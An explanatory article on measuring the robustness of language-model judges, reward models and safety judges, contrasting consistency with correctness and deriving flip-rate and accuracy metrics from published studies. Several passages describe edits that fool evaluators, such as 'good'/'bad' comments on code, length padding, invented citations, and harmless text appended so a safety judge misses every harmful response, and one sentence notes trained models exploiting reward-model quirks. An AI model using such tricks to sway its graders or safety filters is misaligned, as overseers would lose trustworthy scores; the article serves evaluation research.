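# Consistency and correctness as targets for measuring evaluator robustness

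## What a robustness score for an evaluator compares

An evaluator is a model that scores or compares the outputs of other models. Developers use evaluators because human raters are slow and expensive, and because most of what a language model writes has no single correct wording that a simple program could check. Some of an evaluator's mistakes depend on features that should not matter, such as which of two answers comes first or whether an answer uses bullet points. In a robustness test, the tester looks for these mistakes by editing the evaluator's input, running the evaluator again and examining the new verdict.

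The tester can compare the new verdict with either the evaluator's earlier verdict or the right answer. Researchers report both measures as "robustness", but an evaluator can score well on one and badly on the other.

### Judges, reward models and safety judges

A judge is a language model prompted or trained to give a verdict on one output or a pair of outputs. It is typically a general-purpose model prompted with a question, two answers and a request to pick the better one. Judges produce some of the scores on public leaderboards. For example, Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests and ranks models, uses a panel of judges to compare models' work in pairs on 220 knowledge-work tasks (*Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*). *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) notes that judges are also used to give feedback while a model trains and to label or generate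 data.

A reward model gives a response a numerical score. Developers use it to pick the best of several responses to the same prompt, or as the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where a model learns to write responses that score highly. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for reward models, found that accuracy on the benchmark was a good guide to how well a reward model picks responses, but that high accuracy was necessary and not sufficient for good results in training. Training demands more of a reward model because it pushes the model being trained towards whatever raises the score. If the reward model has learned to favour something irrelevant, the model being trained will tend to learn to produce it.

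A safety judge decides whether a response is harmful. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) names three places where these decisions matter: safety benchmarks, automated attempts to break a model's safeguards, and live filters on deployed systems.

Errors in an evaluator carry over into leaderboards, training signals and claims about safety. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), judges misclassified between 9% and 24% of recorded attempts by AI agents to carry out tasks on a phone. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) checked safety judges against 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' mistakes inflated the reported success of many attacks.

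### The clean verdict, the edited verdict and the label

A robustness test can compare at most three things. The clean verdict is the evaluator's verdict on the unedited input, and the edited verdict is its verdict on the edited input. The label is the answer the tester takes as true, obtained independently of the evaluator under test.

Ye, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, define all three in one place. Their "robustness rate" is the share of items on which the clean and edited verdicts agree. They also define an "original accuracy", which sets the clean verdict against the label, and a "hacked accuracy", which does the same for the edited verdict. Between them these cover every possible pairing:

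| Comparison | Target | What a high score shows | Needs a label? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean verdict with edited verdict | Consistency | The edit seldom changed the verdict | No |
| Clean verdict with label | Correctness before the edit | The evaluator is usually right on ordinary inputs | Yes |
| Edited verdict with label | Correctness after the edit | The evaluator is usually right on edited inputs | Yes |

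Consistency is the share of items on which the verdict stays the same after the edit. Correctness is agreement with the label, and a tester can measure it before or after the edit. Ye and colleagues also use the term "consistency rate", but theirs compares two runs on the same unedited input, so it measures how much the verdict varies without an edit.

A geometry question in *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) shows how consistency and correctness differ as targets. A triangle ABC is inscribed in a circle with AB as a diameter, angle A is 14 degrees, and the question asks for angle B. Because AB is a diameter, angle C is 90 degrees, so angle B is 76 degrees. One response reaches this answer. The other mistakenly places the right angle at B and answers 90 degrees. The correct response puts its result in a box, while the wrong one puts its result under the heading "Answer".

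Suppose a judge reads the pair and prefers the response that says 90. The tester then swaps the two layouts, so that 90 appears in the box and 76 under the heading, and the judge still prefers 90. This item counts as a success for consistency because the verdict stayed the same when the layout changed, but both verdicts are incorrect. An item that the evaluator judges wrongly in the same way before and after the edit is a stable error. Without the label, the tester cannot distinguish it from an item on which the judge chose 76 both times.

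A changed verdict is more informative than an unchanged one. If only two verdicts are possible and the edit doesn't affect which is correct, a judge that changes its verdict must have been wrong once, even if the tester doesn't know which time. If the verdict stays the same, the judge could have been right both times or wrong both times.

Ye and colleagues use the robustness rate for nine of the twelve biases they study and accuracy for one. On pairs of answers to factual questions, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, kept its verdict 97.7% of the time when the edit made an answer longer, and 69.9% of the time when the edit gave an answer an emotional tone. The second result is clearly bad, because each changed verdict means GPT-4o was wrong either before or after the edit. The first is good only to the extent that GPT-4o was choosing the better answer to begin with.

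*Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach and gives credit only when both verdicts match the label, because "a stably wrong judge is no more deployable than an unstable one". That seems right for a judge that filters individual responses. It is a little too strong for a judge that only ranks systems, since an error that affects every system equally might leave the ranking intact. Labels would still be needed to know that the error affected them equally.

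Other papers mix the two targets. Wu and colleagues define robustness as consistency under edits that preserve meaning, but report how far accuracy against the label drops. *Judge Reliability Harness* (Dev, Sloan and colleagues, 2026), a testing library from the RAND Corporation, calls its formatting, paraphrase and length tests "consistency" tests, but scores them by the share of verdicts that match an expected label. Neither choice is a mistake, but a metric's name is poor evidence of what it compares, and two "robustness" figures from different papers may not be comparable.

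### Kinds of edit

Most robustness tests rely on label-preserving edits, which are changes to the input that should not alter the correct verdict. Whether an edit qualifies depends on what the evaluator is supposed to assess. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, point out that making a text more formal preserves the label if the criterion is whether a scientific claim outruns its evidence, but may change it if the criterion is tone. The size of an edit does not show whether it preserves the label. A two-word change can reverse the correct verdict by turning "some" into "all", while a complete rewrite can leave the verdict the same.

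Reordering is the simplest edit. The tester shows a judge the same two answers in the opposite order. The text of the answers does not change, so the answer labeled better is almost certainly still the better one, and the test works on any benchmark made of pairs. A consistent judge must pick the same answer both times, so if it chose A before the swap, it should choose B after.

Restyling changes how a response is presented but keeps its content. Eiras and colleagues had a language model rewrite responses as bullet lists, formal news copy and stories. Dev and colleagues made much lighter edits, adding blank lines, extra spaces or indentation without changing any words.

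Li and colleagues test whether a judge mistakes length for quality by padding the flawed answer in each pair to about twice its length without improving it. If a judge is biased towards length and already prefers the flawed answer, it is even less likely to switch after the padding. Its initial errors therefore tend to survive the edit and count as consistent.

Paraphrasing is meant to change the wording but keep the meaning. Wu and colleagues used a language model to reword both prompts and responses. They also translated texts from English into Spanish and back five times, and discarded results that scored too low on an automatic measure of similarity to the original. They concede that such edits do not always preserve meaning perfectly.

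Adversarial text is text added to mislead the evaluator. Wu and colleagues added the comment "bad" to every line of correct computer code and "good" to every line of incorrect code, which doesn't change how the code runs. Eiras and colleagues attached long harmless passages to harmful responses. The correct label was still "harmful" because the harmful content remained, but WildGuard, one of the four safety judges they tested, went from missing 2% of the harmful responses to missing all of them.

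Careful testers check that their edits preserve the label. Eiras and colleagues had people relabel the restyled responses without seeing the original labels, and found at least 99% agreement for every style. Wu and colleagues worried that even a row of stray quotation marks might justify a slightly lower score, so they applied most edits to both responses in a pair and checked which one scored higher. Li and colleagues declined to restyle some existing benchmarks because the human raters had expressed preferences about the original texts, style included. Some tests deliberately use edits that change the correct verdict, and an evaluator fails these if its verdict stays the same.

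### Where the labels come from

One source of reference labels is human judgment. In the safety data that Eiras and colleagues used, each response has a label for whether it is harmful, decided by a majority of three annotators. MT-Bench, a widely used set of conversations for testing judges, includes expert human preferences between pairs of answers.

Other benchmarks use questions with checkable answers, so they don't depend on raters' preferences. JudgeBench, for example, contains 350 pairs of responses to problems in areas such as mathematics and coding. In each pair, one response is right and the other is wrong.

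The third method is to plant errors. Li and colleagues started from questions with known answers in medicine, law, science and other fields. They had GPT-4o expand each correct answer into a short explanation and then write a flawed counterpart with one kind of error: a fabricated fact, a reversed piece of reasoning, a claim that was too broad or a missing qualification. GPT-4o then rated how subtle each error was under a second prompt, and the pipeline rewrote the obvious ones up to three times. This produced 2,092 pairs whose labels follow from how they were built. GPT-4o was also one of the seven judges tested, so Li and colleagues checked whether it had an advantage on its own planted errors and found that it ranked sixth.

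Labels from any of these sources can be wrong, and they do not all measure the same thing. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 judges on several benchmarks. On MT-Bench, where the labels are human preferences, GPT-4o agreed with the label on 83.2% of comparisons and Claude Opus 4.6 on 84.8%, leaving out those that the human raters called a tie. On JudgeBench, where the labels are based on checkable answers, GPT-4o agreed on 66.7% of pairs and Claude Opus 4.6 on 95.6%. Reports should therefore give the source of the labels with a correctness score, just as they should give the edit with a consistency score.

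### Reliability and validity

Social scientists have long drawn a similar distinction for questionnaires and exams. A measure is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure. A bathroom scale that always reads half a kilogram too high is reliable but not valid. Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example, a thermometer that shows the same reading whatever its surroundings. Chehbouni and colleagues describe the distinction in terms of error, with random error reducing reliability and systematic error reducing validity.

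Norman and colleagues found a judge close to this description in Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. Its reliability across repeated runs on the same items was 0.992 out of 1, but it had the worst position bias of the 21 judges. When comparisons were run in both orders, the first-listed answer's share of wins was 19 percentage points away from an even split. Repeating the runs could not reveal this bias because the model showed the same bias each time.

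Consistency under edits extends reliability from repeated inputs to altered ones, and correctness is closer to validity, but these correspondences are only approximate. Position bias, for example, is a systematic error and so a problem of validity, but swapping the order of the answers reveals it as inconsistency, even without labels for the correct verdicts. Consistency tests can therefore catch some systematic errors, but only those that depend on the edited feature. A judge that cannot solve a geometry problem can still pass a test that changes only the layout of the answers.

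Researchers differ on what the field neglects. Chehbouni and colleagues wrote in 2025 that research on judges had concentrated on reliability, including stability under small changes of style, and had left validity underexplored. In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) complain that safety judges are rarely tested beyond their agreement with humans on simple, static benchmarks. Both criticisms can be true, because stability tests often edit the inputs without using labels, and static benchmarks have labels but don't edit the inputs. Neither method measures how often an evaluator is right after an edit.

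*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) proposes testing judges in two phases. The first checks whether a judge's ratings stay consistent across variations of the prompt, without using human ratings. Only judges that pass are then compared with human ratings. This is a sensible way to save labelling effort, since a judge whose verdicts change with the wording of the prompt cannot be right every time. Judges that pass the first phase still need the second.

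## Four possible outcomes per test item and the metrics built from them

If an evaluator has only two possible verdicts and the edit preserves the label, each test item can turn out in one of four ways. The clean verdict is either right or wrong, and so is the edited verdict. Call the shares of items with each outcome *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*:

| | Edited verdict right | Edited verdict wrong |
|---|---|---|
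| Clean verdict right | *a* | *b* |
| Clean verdict wrong | *c* | *d* |

The four shares add up to 100%. The edit made the evaluator's verdict wrong on the items in *b* and happened to make it right on the items in *c*. The items in *d* are stable errors, because the evaluator was wrong both times and, with only one possible wrong verdict per item, must have given the same verdict both times.

The common robustness metrics are sums, differences and ratios of these shares, and they can rank two judges differently. Suppose judges P and Q each compare 100 pairs of answers before and after an edit. The counts for *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* are 60, 5, 5 and 30 for P, and 80, 15, 0 and 5 for Q.

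| Metric | Formula | Judge P | Judge Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | *a* + *b* | 65% | 95% |
| Edited accuracy | *a* + *c* | 65% | 80% |
| Strict accuracy | *a* | 60% | 80% |
| Consistency | *a* + *d* | 90% | 85% |
| Flip rate, *F* | *b* + *c* | 10% | 15% |
| Accuracy drop | *b* − *c* | 0 points | 15 points |
| Flip rate among items the judge first got right | *b* / (*a* + *b*) | 7.7% | 15.8% |

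Q is the better choice for anyone who wants correct verdicts, although P looks more robust on the last four rows. Even on edited inputs, Q is right 80 times and P is right 65 times. P is wrong both times on 30 pairs, which make up a third of the pairs on which it is consistent.

Q's accuracy drop still matters because all of its flips go from right to wrong, and someone could use the edit to fool Q. Q needs to learn to ignore the edit. P's flips go equally in both directions and look more like noise. P needs to get better at telling good answers from bad ones.

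### How the metrics constrain one another

Consistency exceeds strict accuracy by the share of stable errors, since (*a* + *d*) − *a* = *d*. Li and colleagues found gaps between 1.6 and 19.9 percentage points in real judges when they swapped the order of the answers.

The flip rate is always at least as large as the accuracy drop. Neither *b* nor *c* can be negative, so *b* + *c* is at least *b* − *c*, and the two are equal only if every flip goes the same way. Flips in opposite directions cancel out in the accuracy drop but still count toward the flip rate. *Sirius-Tiamat* (2026), which tests how far a small decision model can shrink before its decisions change, treats accuracy as the weaker signal because a model can change 3% of its answers and keep the same accuracy.

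In *Accuracy is Not All You Need*, Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) measured how much cancellation happens when developers compress a language model, for instance by storing its weights with fewer bits. Compression changes the model rather than its input, but the arithmetic is the same. Six compression schemes changed accuracy by at most 2% across seven tasks, yet up to 13.6% of answers switched between right and wrong.

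A disturbance can fix about as many answers as it breaks. Dutta and colleagues argue that this happens because a model's wrong answers tend to be close calls, where its top choice barely beats the runner-up, so a small disturbance changes them more easily. With one 4-bit scheme, the largest Llama 2 model changed 5.0% of its correct answers on a general-knowledge test and 13.2% of its incorrect ones. For a two-way verdict, flips cancel exactly when the flip rate of wrong verdicts divided by that of right ones equals the ratio of right to wrong clean verdicts. A judge with 75% clean accuracy therefore shows no drop if its wrong verdicts are three times as likely to flip as its right ones.

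Strict accuracy follows from three other metrics:

strict accuracy = (clean accuracy + edited accuracy + consistency − 1) / 2

To prove this, we add the three metrics on the right, which gives 3*a* + *b* + *c* + *d*. Because the four shares add up to 1, this sum equals 2*a* + 1, and subtracting 1 and halving leaves *a*. Subtracting *a* from clean accuracy, edited accuracy and consistency then gives *b*, *c* and *d*, respectively. A reader can therefore recover all four shares from a paper that reports the three metrics on the same items.

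The accuracies before and after the edit don't determine a judge's strict accuracy or flip rate. If a judge scores 80% both times, its strict accuracy could be anything from 60% to 80%, and its flip rate anything from 0% to 40%.

Since every flip involves one wrong verdict, the flip rate also sets a minimum for an evaluator's average error rate, even without labels. The error rate is *c* + *d* before the edit and *b* + *d* after it, so the mean is *d* + (*b* + *c*)/2, or *d* + *F*/2. Since *d* cannot be negative, the mean is at least *F*/2. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) proves a more general version for multiple-choice questions.

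Consistency gives no such guarantee of accuracy. The mean accuracy over the two versions is *a* + *F*/2, which can lie anywhere between *F*/2 and 1 − *F*/2. A flip rate of 10% is therefore compatible with a mean accuracy anywhere from 5% to 95%, and a flip rate of zero is compatible with any accuracy. For the invented judges, the flip rates imply a mean error of at least 5% for P and 7.5% for Q, but the true errors are 35% and 12.5%. Ranking the judges by the minimum error, which can be computed without labels, would wrongly place P ahead of Q.

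More consistent models are often more accurate. Ok and colleagues tested 41 models on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks, reordering the options, and found a rank correlation of −0.95 between flip rate and accuracy. Flip rate may therefore be a fair guide to accuracy when comparing models of very different ability, but it is a worse guide once someone has tried to lower it. When Ok and colleagues combined each model's answers under an ordering and its reverse, the flip rate fell and accuracy rose by 2.8 points, but the share of questions on which the model consistently chose a wrong option rose by 6.2 points.

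The choice of metric doesn't matter if a judge's clean verdicts are always correct, because *c* and *d* are both zero. Consistency, edited accuracy and strict accuracy then all equal *a*, and the flip rate and the accuracy drop both equal *b*. More generally, if the clean error rate is *e*, consistency differs from strict accuracy and from edited accuracy by at most *e*, and the flip rate exceeds the drop by at most 2*e*. At a clean error rate of 2%, these differences are at most 2 and 4 percentage points. On difficult items, where clean error is high, the differences can be large enough to change which judge looks better.

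### Which items the flip rate counts

A flip rate can be a share of all items or of a subset. *Are You Sure?* (2023), an experiment in which researchers challenged a model's answers and recorded whether they changed, defines the probability of a flip over all items, over items the model first got right, and over items it first got wrong. In the notation here, these are *b* + *c*, *b*/(*a* + *b*) and *c*/(*c* + *d*). They are 10%, 7.7% and 14.3% for P, and 15%, 15.8% and 0% for Q.

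A metric that counts only items the judge first got right measures how often the edit does damage, and every flip it counts is an error. But it leaves out all of the judge's initial mistakes, so even though it uses labels, it is a poor measure of how often the judge is right. P still beats Q on it despite being wrong on 35 clean items to Q's 5. A judge that got only ten items right, and kept all ten verdicts, would have a perfect score.

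The restriction also means each judge is tested on different items. A weak judge's correct verdicts are probably mostly on easy items, where verdicts are harder to flip. Testers can avoid this by comparing judges only on items that all of them initially got right, although this leaves a smaller and easier set. Reporting clean accuracy next to the conditional flip rate is simpler, because multiplying clean accuracy by one minus that rate gives the strict accuracy.

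Another option is to drop the items that flip and report accuracy on the rest, *a*/(*a* + *d*). This is 66.7% for P and 94.1% for Q, which ranks the judges sensibly. But this metric can make an unstable judge look much better than it is. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) studied judges that compare how relevant two passages are to a search. Between about 24% and over 45% of comparisons ended in ties, which the study attributes to preferences that reversed when the passages swapped places. Excluding ties, every model's accuracy was above 85%. A judge that ties on 45% of items and is right on 85% of the others is right on only about 47% of all items.

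### Ties, numerical scores and several edits

Many judges can declare a tie, so when one answer is better, they can be wrong in two ways. A judge might call a tie before the edit and pick the worse answer after it, changing its verdict without being right either time. Let *w* be the share of items on which the judge gives two different wrong verdicts. These items belong to *d* but count as flips, so the flip rate *F* becomes *b* + *c* + *w* and consistency becomes *a* + *d* − *w*. Stable errors are now *d* − *w*, which is still the gap between consistency and strict accuracy. The minimum error of *F*/2 still holds, but the formula for strict accuracy now gives a result that is too low by *w*/2.

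The same thing happens whenever there are more than two possible answers. Dutta and colleagues excluded changes from one wrong answer to another from their flip rates, and report that including them would have raised the rates by a further 20–40%. *Evaluating LLM Robustness Under Domain-Specific Prompt Perturbations in Public Health Applications* (2026) includes them. Two of its models, Qwen2.5-7B and GPT-4.1-Nano, both flipped on about 19.5% of items under one kind of edit, but their accuracy fell by 6 and 8 points respectively. The paper attributes this difference to Qwen switching more often between wrong labels. That may be right, but the flip rates and accuracy drops alone don't establish it, since Qwen's accuracy would also have fallen less if more of its flips went from wrong to right.

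Testers also need a rule for scoring ties. *JudgeBench* (2024) shows each pair to the judge in both orders and counts one correct choice plus one tie as a correct verdict. Two ties, or two contradictory choices, count as incorrect. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) counts an evenly split answer as half correct. A judge that picks the better answer in one order and calls a tie in the other gets full credit under JudgeBench's rule, an average of three-quarters if a tie counts as half, and zero under strict accuracy.

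With numerical scores, the tester has to decide what counts as a change. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), a study of how much judges vary between runs, defines perfect consistency on a 1–10 scale as the same score every time. By that standard, a change from 7 to 8 is as much a failure as a change from 2 to 9. The tester can instead set a pass mark, which turns each score into a pass or a fail, so the four-outcome table applies again. The results then depend on where the pass mark is. If it is 5, a change from 4 to 6 flips the verdict, but a change from 6 to 10 does not.

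Comparing the scores of two responses avoids the need for a pass mark but produces ties. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5 scored responses separately and gave identical scores to 67% of pairs. When it saw the responses side by side, it picked a winner in 97.9% of the 3,662 tied pairs where the reference answer favoured one response, and its picks were 78.5% accurate. Coarse scores can therefore make a judge look more consistent than it is, since an edit may shift its preference without breaking the tie. To detect such shifts, *Sirius-Tiamat* also measures how far the model's probabilities move when its decision stays the same.

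Some tests apply several edits to each item. The tester can average the results over the edits or count an item as flipped if any edit changes the verdict. Under the any-edit rule, the flip rate rises with the number of edits because each one is another chance to change the verdict. Strict accuracy falls for the same reason if it requires a correct verdict on every version. A flip rate counted this way from two versions of each item is not comparable with one from ten.

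More versions also weaken the label-free minimum. An item that flips somewhere among *n* versions may be wrong on only one of them, so a flip rate of *F* guarantees a mean error of only *F*/*n*. Ok and colleagues prove the general result that a question with *K* options, shown in *K* different orders, yields at least one wrong answer if the model's choice ever changes. With a two-way verdict, the tester can raise this minimum by counting the votes. If a judge splits six to four over ten versions, at least four verdicts must be wrong, whichever answer is correct.

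*Metric assessment protocol in the context of answer fluctuation on MCQ tasks* (2025) compared metrics for tests that reorder multiple-choice options, and found that the best one depended on whether correctness was part of the target. The best predictor of how much answers would vary over all possible orders was how much they varied when the options were rotated in a cycle, which takes far fewer runs to measure. When the metric also had to reflect the model's original accuracy, the paper's "worst accuracy" metric did best.

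### Judges near chance

An accuracy drop is hard to interpret if the judge's accuracy was already close to chance before the edit. If a judge guesses at random on pairs where each answer is equally likely to be the better one, a quarter of the items fall into each of the four outcomes on average. Its accuracy is 50% before and after the edit, so its expected drop is zero, although its flip rate is 50% and its strict accuracy is only 25%.

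A judge can also score at chance without guessing. If it always picks the answer with more commas, and commas have nothing to do with quality, it will be right about half the time. An edit that leaves the commas alone will never change its verdict. Its expected drop is again zero, but its consistency is 100% and its strict accuracy is 50%. The drop therefore cannot distinguish this judge from one that guesses at random.

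More generally, an edit that destroys a judge's ability to tell the answers apart lowers its accuracy to 50%, so the expected drop is the clean accuracy minus 50 points. On 139 especially difficult pairs, Li and colleagues measured an overall accuracy of 51.1% for GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and 76.3% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. If both were reduced to guessing, Claude would lose about 26 points and GPT-4o-mini about one. A one-point drop would be impossible to detect on so few items, since the 95% interval for GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 44% to 59%.

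Edits that favour the wrong answer are an exception, because they can cause a large drop even when a judge starts near chance. For example, padding the flawed answer can push the accuracy of a judge biased toward long answers well below 50%. A small drop is reassuring only if clean accuracy was well above chance.

### Origins in adversarial machine learning

These metrics have precedents in adversarial machine learning, which studies small changes to an input that cause a model to make mistakes. Researchers in that field disagreed about what counts as a successful attack. In *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) sorted the definitions by whether they compare the classifier's output on the altered input with its output on the original, the true label of the original, or the true label of the altered input. They showed that all three agree if the classifier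 labels the original correctly and the alteration doesn't change the true label.

*Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) notes that researchers usually don't have the true label of the altered input. If they assume that the edit preserves the label, they can use the original label for both versions.

In *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2018) defined robustness as the distance from an input to the nearest one that the classifier labels differently. They observed that only a constant classifier, which gives the same answer to everything, could keep this distance above a fixed minimum everywhere. They therefore proposed "astuteness", the share of inputs on which a classifier is both accurate and robust within a given distance. Astuteness is the counterpart of strict accuracy, but it covers all alterations up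 to that distance instead of a single edit. In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) adopted the idea for safety assessments, giving the example of a classifier that is perfectly robust but unreliable because it answers "dog" to every input.

The equivalent among evaluators is a safety judge that calls every response harmful. It is perfectly consistent under any edit, and its strict accuracy equals the share of harmful responses in the test. It would score 90% on a test where 90% of responses are harmful, so the balance of labels matters even for metrics that use them. A judge that always picks the first-listed answer is just as consistent under a change of style, but its flip rate is 100% when the answers are swapped, so its mean error must be at least 50%.

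*Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) splits a classifier's "robust error" into two parts. The natural error is the share of inputs it gets wrong without any alteration, or *c* + *d*. The boundary error is the share it gets right but that some permitted alteration would turn into a mistake, which corresponds to *b*. Robust error is therefore *b* + *c* + *d*, which equals one minus strict accuracy, again over all permitted alterations.

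A constant classifier can have a lower robust error than a perfect one, even though robust error uses labels. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true label alternates between negative and positive in strips as wide as the largest permitted alteration. The best possible classifier labels every input correctly, so its natural error is zero. But a permitted alteration can move any input into a neighbouring strip, where the classifier's output changes, so its boundary error and robust error are both 100%. A classifier that always outputs "positive" is wrong on half of the inputs, but its output never changes, so its robust error is 50%.

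The constant classifier wins because the measure keeps using the original label after the alteration has changed the truth. When the best classifier changes its answer in the next strip, the new answer is correct, but the measure counts it as an error. This cannot happen with label-preserving edits, so an evaluator that is always right has a strict accuracy of 100%, and a constant evaluator can match it only if every test item has the same label.

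## Measuring change from the evaluator's own clean verdict

Many consistency tests follow CALM, the benchmark that Ye and colleagues built to look for biases in judges.

In a typical CALM item, a judge picks the better of two answers. The tester then makes one change, such as adding an invented book reference to the rejected answer, and checks whether the judge's choice stays the same. CALM uses between 150 and 500 items per bias.

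Some of CALM's edits follow a fixed template, such as a sentence claiming that 90% of people prefer one of the answers. Others depend on what the answer says, so a language model writes them, for instance by rewriting an answer in a fearful tone. Ye and colleagues require that an edit preserve the label but be large enough to expose any bias.

They treat a changed verdict as a sign of bias, and each changed verdict lowers the robustness rate (RR). But they ran their judges at a temperature of 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance enters into a model's choice of each word, and at 0.7 a judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. They therefore also sent each unedited prompt a second time to measure the consistency rate (CR), the share of verdicts that stay the same without an edit.

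How often an evaluator keeps its verdicts after a change can only be interpreted alongside how often it keeps them when nothing changes. ChatGPT kept 56.6% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places and 90.6% when nothing changed, so the order clearly mattered. GPT-4-Turbo kept 85.8% of its verdicts when model names replaced the anonymous labels on the answers and 85.6% when nothing changed, so the verdicts that changed, about one in seven, don't show that the names biased it.

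Researchers were still using both rates in late 2026. Casu, Battiato and Cavallaro (2026), in *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges*, renamed them "Precision" (CR) and "Robustness" (RR) and applied them to six judges. Three were diffusion models, which refine a block of text in stages instead of writing it word by word. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the three conventional judges, changed its verdict on 116 of 438 prompts when it was given the same prompt again. The paper's overall score is the product of the two rates and accuracy, so it penalises such a judge twice for chance flips, which lower both rates.

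### The clean verdict is a random draw

Verdicts still vary at temperature zero, a setting testers often use to remove this noise because it should make the model always choose the most probable next word. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Pro compare the answers of two smaller Google models to 50 prompts, running the judge ten times on identical inputs at temperature zero. The judge gave the same verdict every time on 40 prompts, and its verdicts varied on the other ten (20%). The mean flip rate was 6.4%, but the same model won overall in all ten runs.

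The flip rate here is the chance that two runs give different verdicts on an item. Ten runs form 45 pairs, so if the judge picks A seven times and B three times, 21 pairs differ and the item's flip rate is 47%. The average was 32.2% on the ten prompts where the judge's verdict varied between runs, or 6.4% across all 50. CALM's 1 − CR estimates the same quantity from a single pair of runs per item.

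In a larger experiment with four judges and ten candidate models, the flip rate ranged from 0.13% for Claude Haiku 4.5 on one benchmark to 9.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 on another. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate was about 5% on both. No candidate went from beating the baseline model to losing to it, but rankings among close competitors were less stable. On one benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5's top three candidates differed in at least half of the pairs of runs. Chance flips mostly cancel out over hundreds of prompts, but they can still determine the order of two nearly tied models.

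Claude Haiku 4.5 was almost perfectly repeatable in Ayyagari's experiment, but it was the least repeatable judge in the experiment by Casu and colleagues, who ran it at temperature 0.7 on different items. Repetition noise can therefore vary between experiments on the same model, so a tester can't rely on a figure from someone else's paper. Ayyagari did not establish why the noise persists at temperature zero. One suspected cause is that providers process requests in batches, which can change how the computer rounds numbers.

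*The Coin Flip Judge?* also found noise at temperature 0. Two small OpenAI judges compared 29 pairs of answers, 50 times each at temperature 1 and 10 times each at temperature 0. The mean flip rate fell from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini. These figures are not comparable with Ayyagari's because the flip rate here is the share of runs that disagree with the majority, so a seven-to-three split counts as 30% instead of the 47% it would be under Ayyagari's measure. The study randomised the order of the answers between runs, so some of the flips may reflect position instead of chance.

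A tester can get a steadier clean verdict by taking the majority of several runs. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, a single run at temperature 1 matched the majority of 50 runs 86.6% of the time on average, and it took 11 runs to reach 95%. For the less stable half of the items, even 50 runs weren't enough. The judge may have no settled preference on such items, and then there is no stable clean verdict to compare with.

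### Subtracting the flips that repetition causes

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, published in October 2026, turns CALM's two rates into one figure. It takes the share of verdicts that flip after the edit and subtracts the share that flip on mere repetition:

excess = (1 − RR) − (1 − CR) = CR − RR

The study compares ordinary judges with typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. One typed model, Clef, is a modified version of Qwen3.8-27B, which was also one of the ordinary judges. When the answers swapped places, Clef changed 13.9% of its verdicts and Qwen changed 14.8%. When the same prompt was repeated, Clef changed none of its verdicts and Qwen changed about 9%. Subtracting these repeat rates leaves an excess of 14 percentage points for Clef and 6 for Qwen, so Clef appears more sensitive to order even though the two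 swap rates are similar.

The correction also changed the overall comparison. The study ran 13,251 edited prompts, mostly built from CALM's data, on eight typed decision models and seven ordinary judges, of which five were from 2026. The median typed decision model looked more robust than the median 2026 judge in eight of eleven tests when measured by the robustness rate, but in only three when measured by the excess. The typed models had looked better mostly because they hardly ever change a verdict by chance.

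A small excess can be due to chance, and a real one can be too small to matter, so the study counts a bias only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the excess lies above 5 points. By this rule, each typed decision model was biased in three to eight of twelve tests. All eight of these models were biased by position, but none of the 2026 judges were. The excess for position was 37 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o, the two older judges, and at most 6 for the 2026 judges.

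The largest effect came from rewriting answers in an emotional tone, with an excess of 24 to 39 points for the typed models and 29 to 38 for the 2026 judges. These numbers may overstate the bias. Both answers to each question were factually correct, and one was better mainly because it was clearer and more coherent. If the emotional rewrite made the better answer less clear, some of the judges may have been right to change their verdicts. The study had no human ratings of the rewritten answers to check this.

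### Why the excess can be too small

An edit can undo a chance flip, or the other way round, so the excess tends to understate the edit's effect. Suppose the edit reverses a verdict with probability *q* and chance reverses it with probability *r*, where *r* = 1 − CR. With two possible verdicts, a verdict that reverses twice ends up where it began. The edited verdict therefore differs from the clean one only if exactly one of the two reversals happens. If they are independent:

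flips after the edit = *q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*r*

flips on repetition = *r*

excess = *q*(1 − 2*r*) = *q*(2CR − 1)

For example, suppose the edit alone would reverse 20 verdicts in 100, and chance reverses 10 in 100. Chance undoes two of the 20 reversals, leaving 18, and reverses eight of the other 80 verdicts. The tester sees 26 reversals after the edit and 10 on repetition, so the excess is 16 percentage points instead of 20.

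The excess is too low even if the two kinds of reversal are not independent. If both happen on a share *s* of the items, the excess is *q* − 2*s*, which can't be more than *q*. The excess falls furthest below *q* when chance and the edit reverse verdicts on the same items, as they probably do on close calls. In an extreme case, a judge picks each of two answers half the time, and an edit makes it pick A every time. The edited verdict then differs from the clean one half the time, but so does a second verdict without the edit, so the excess is zero.

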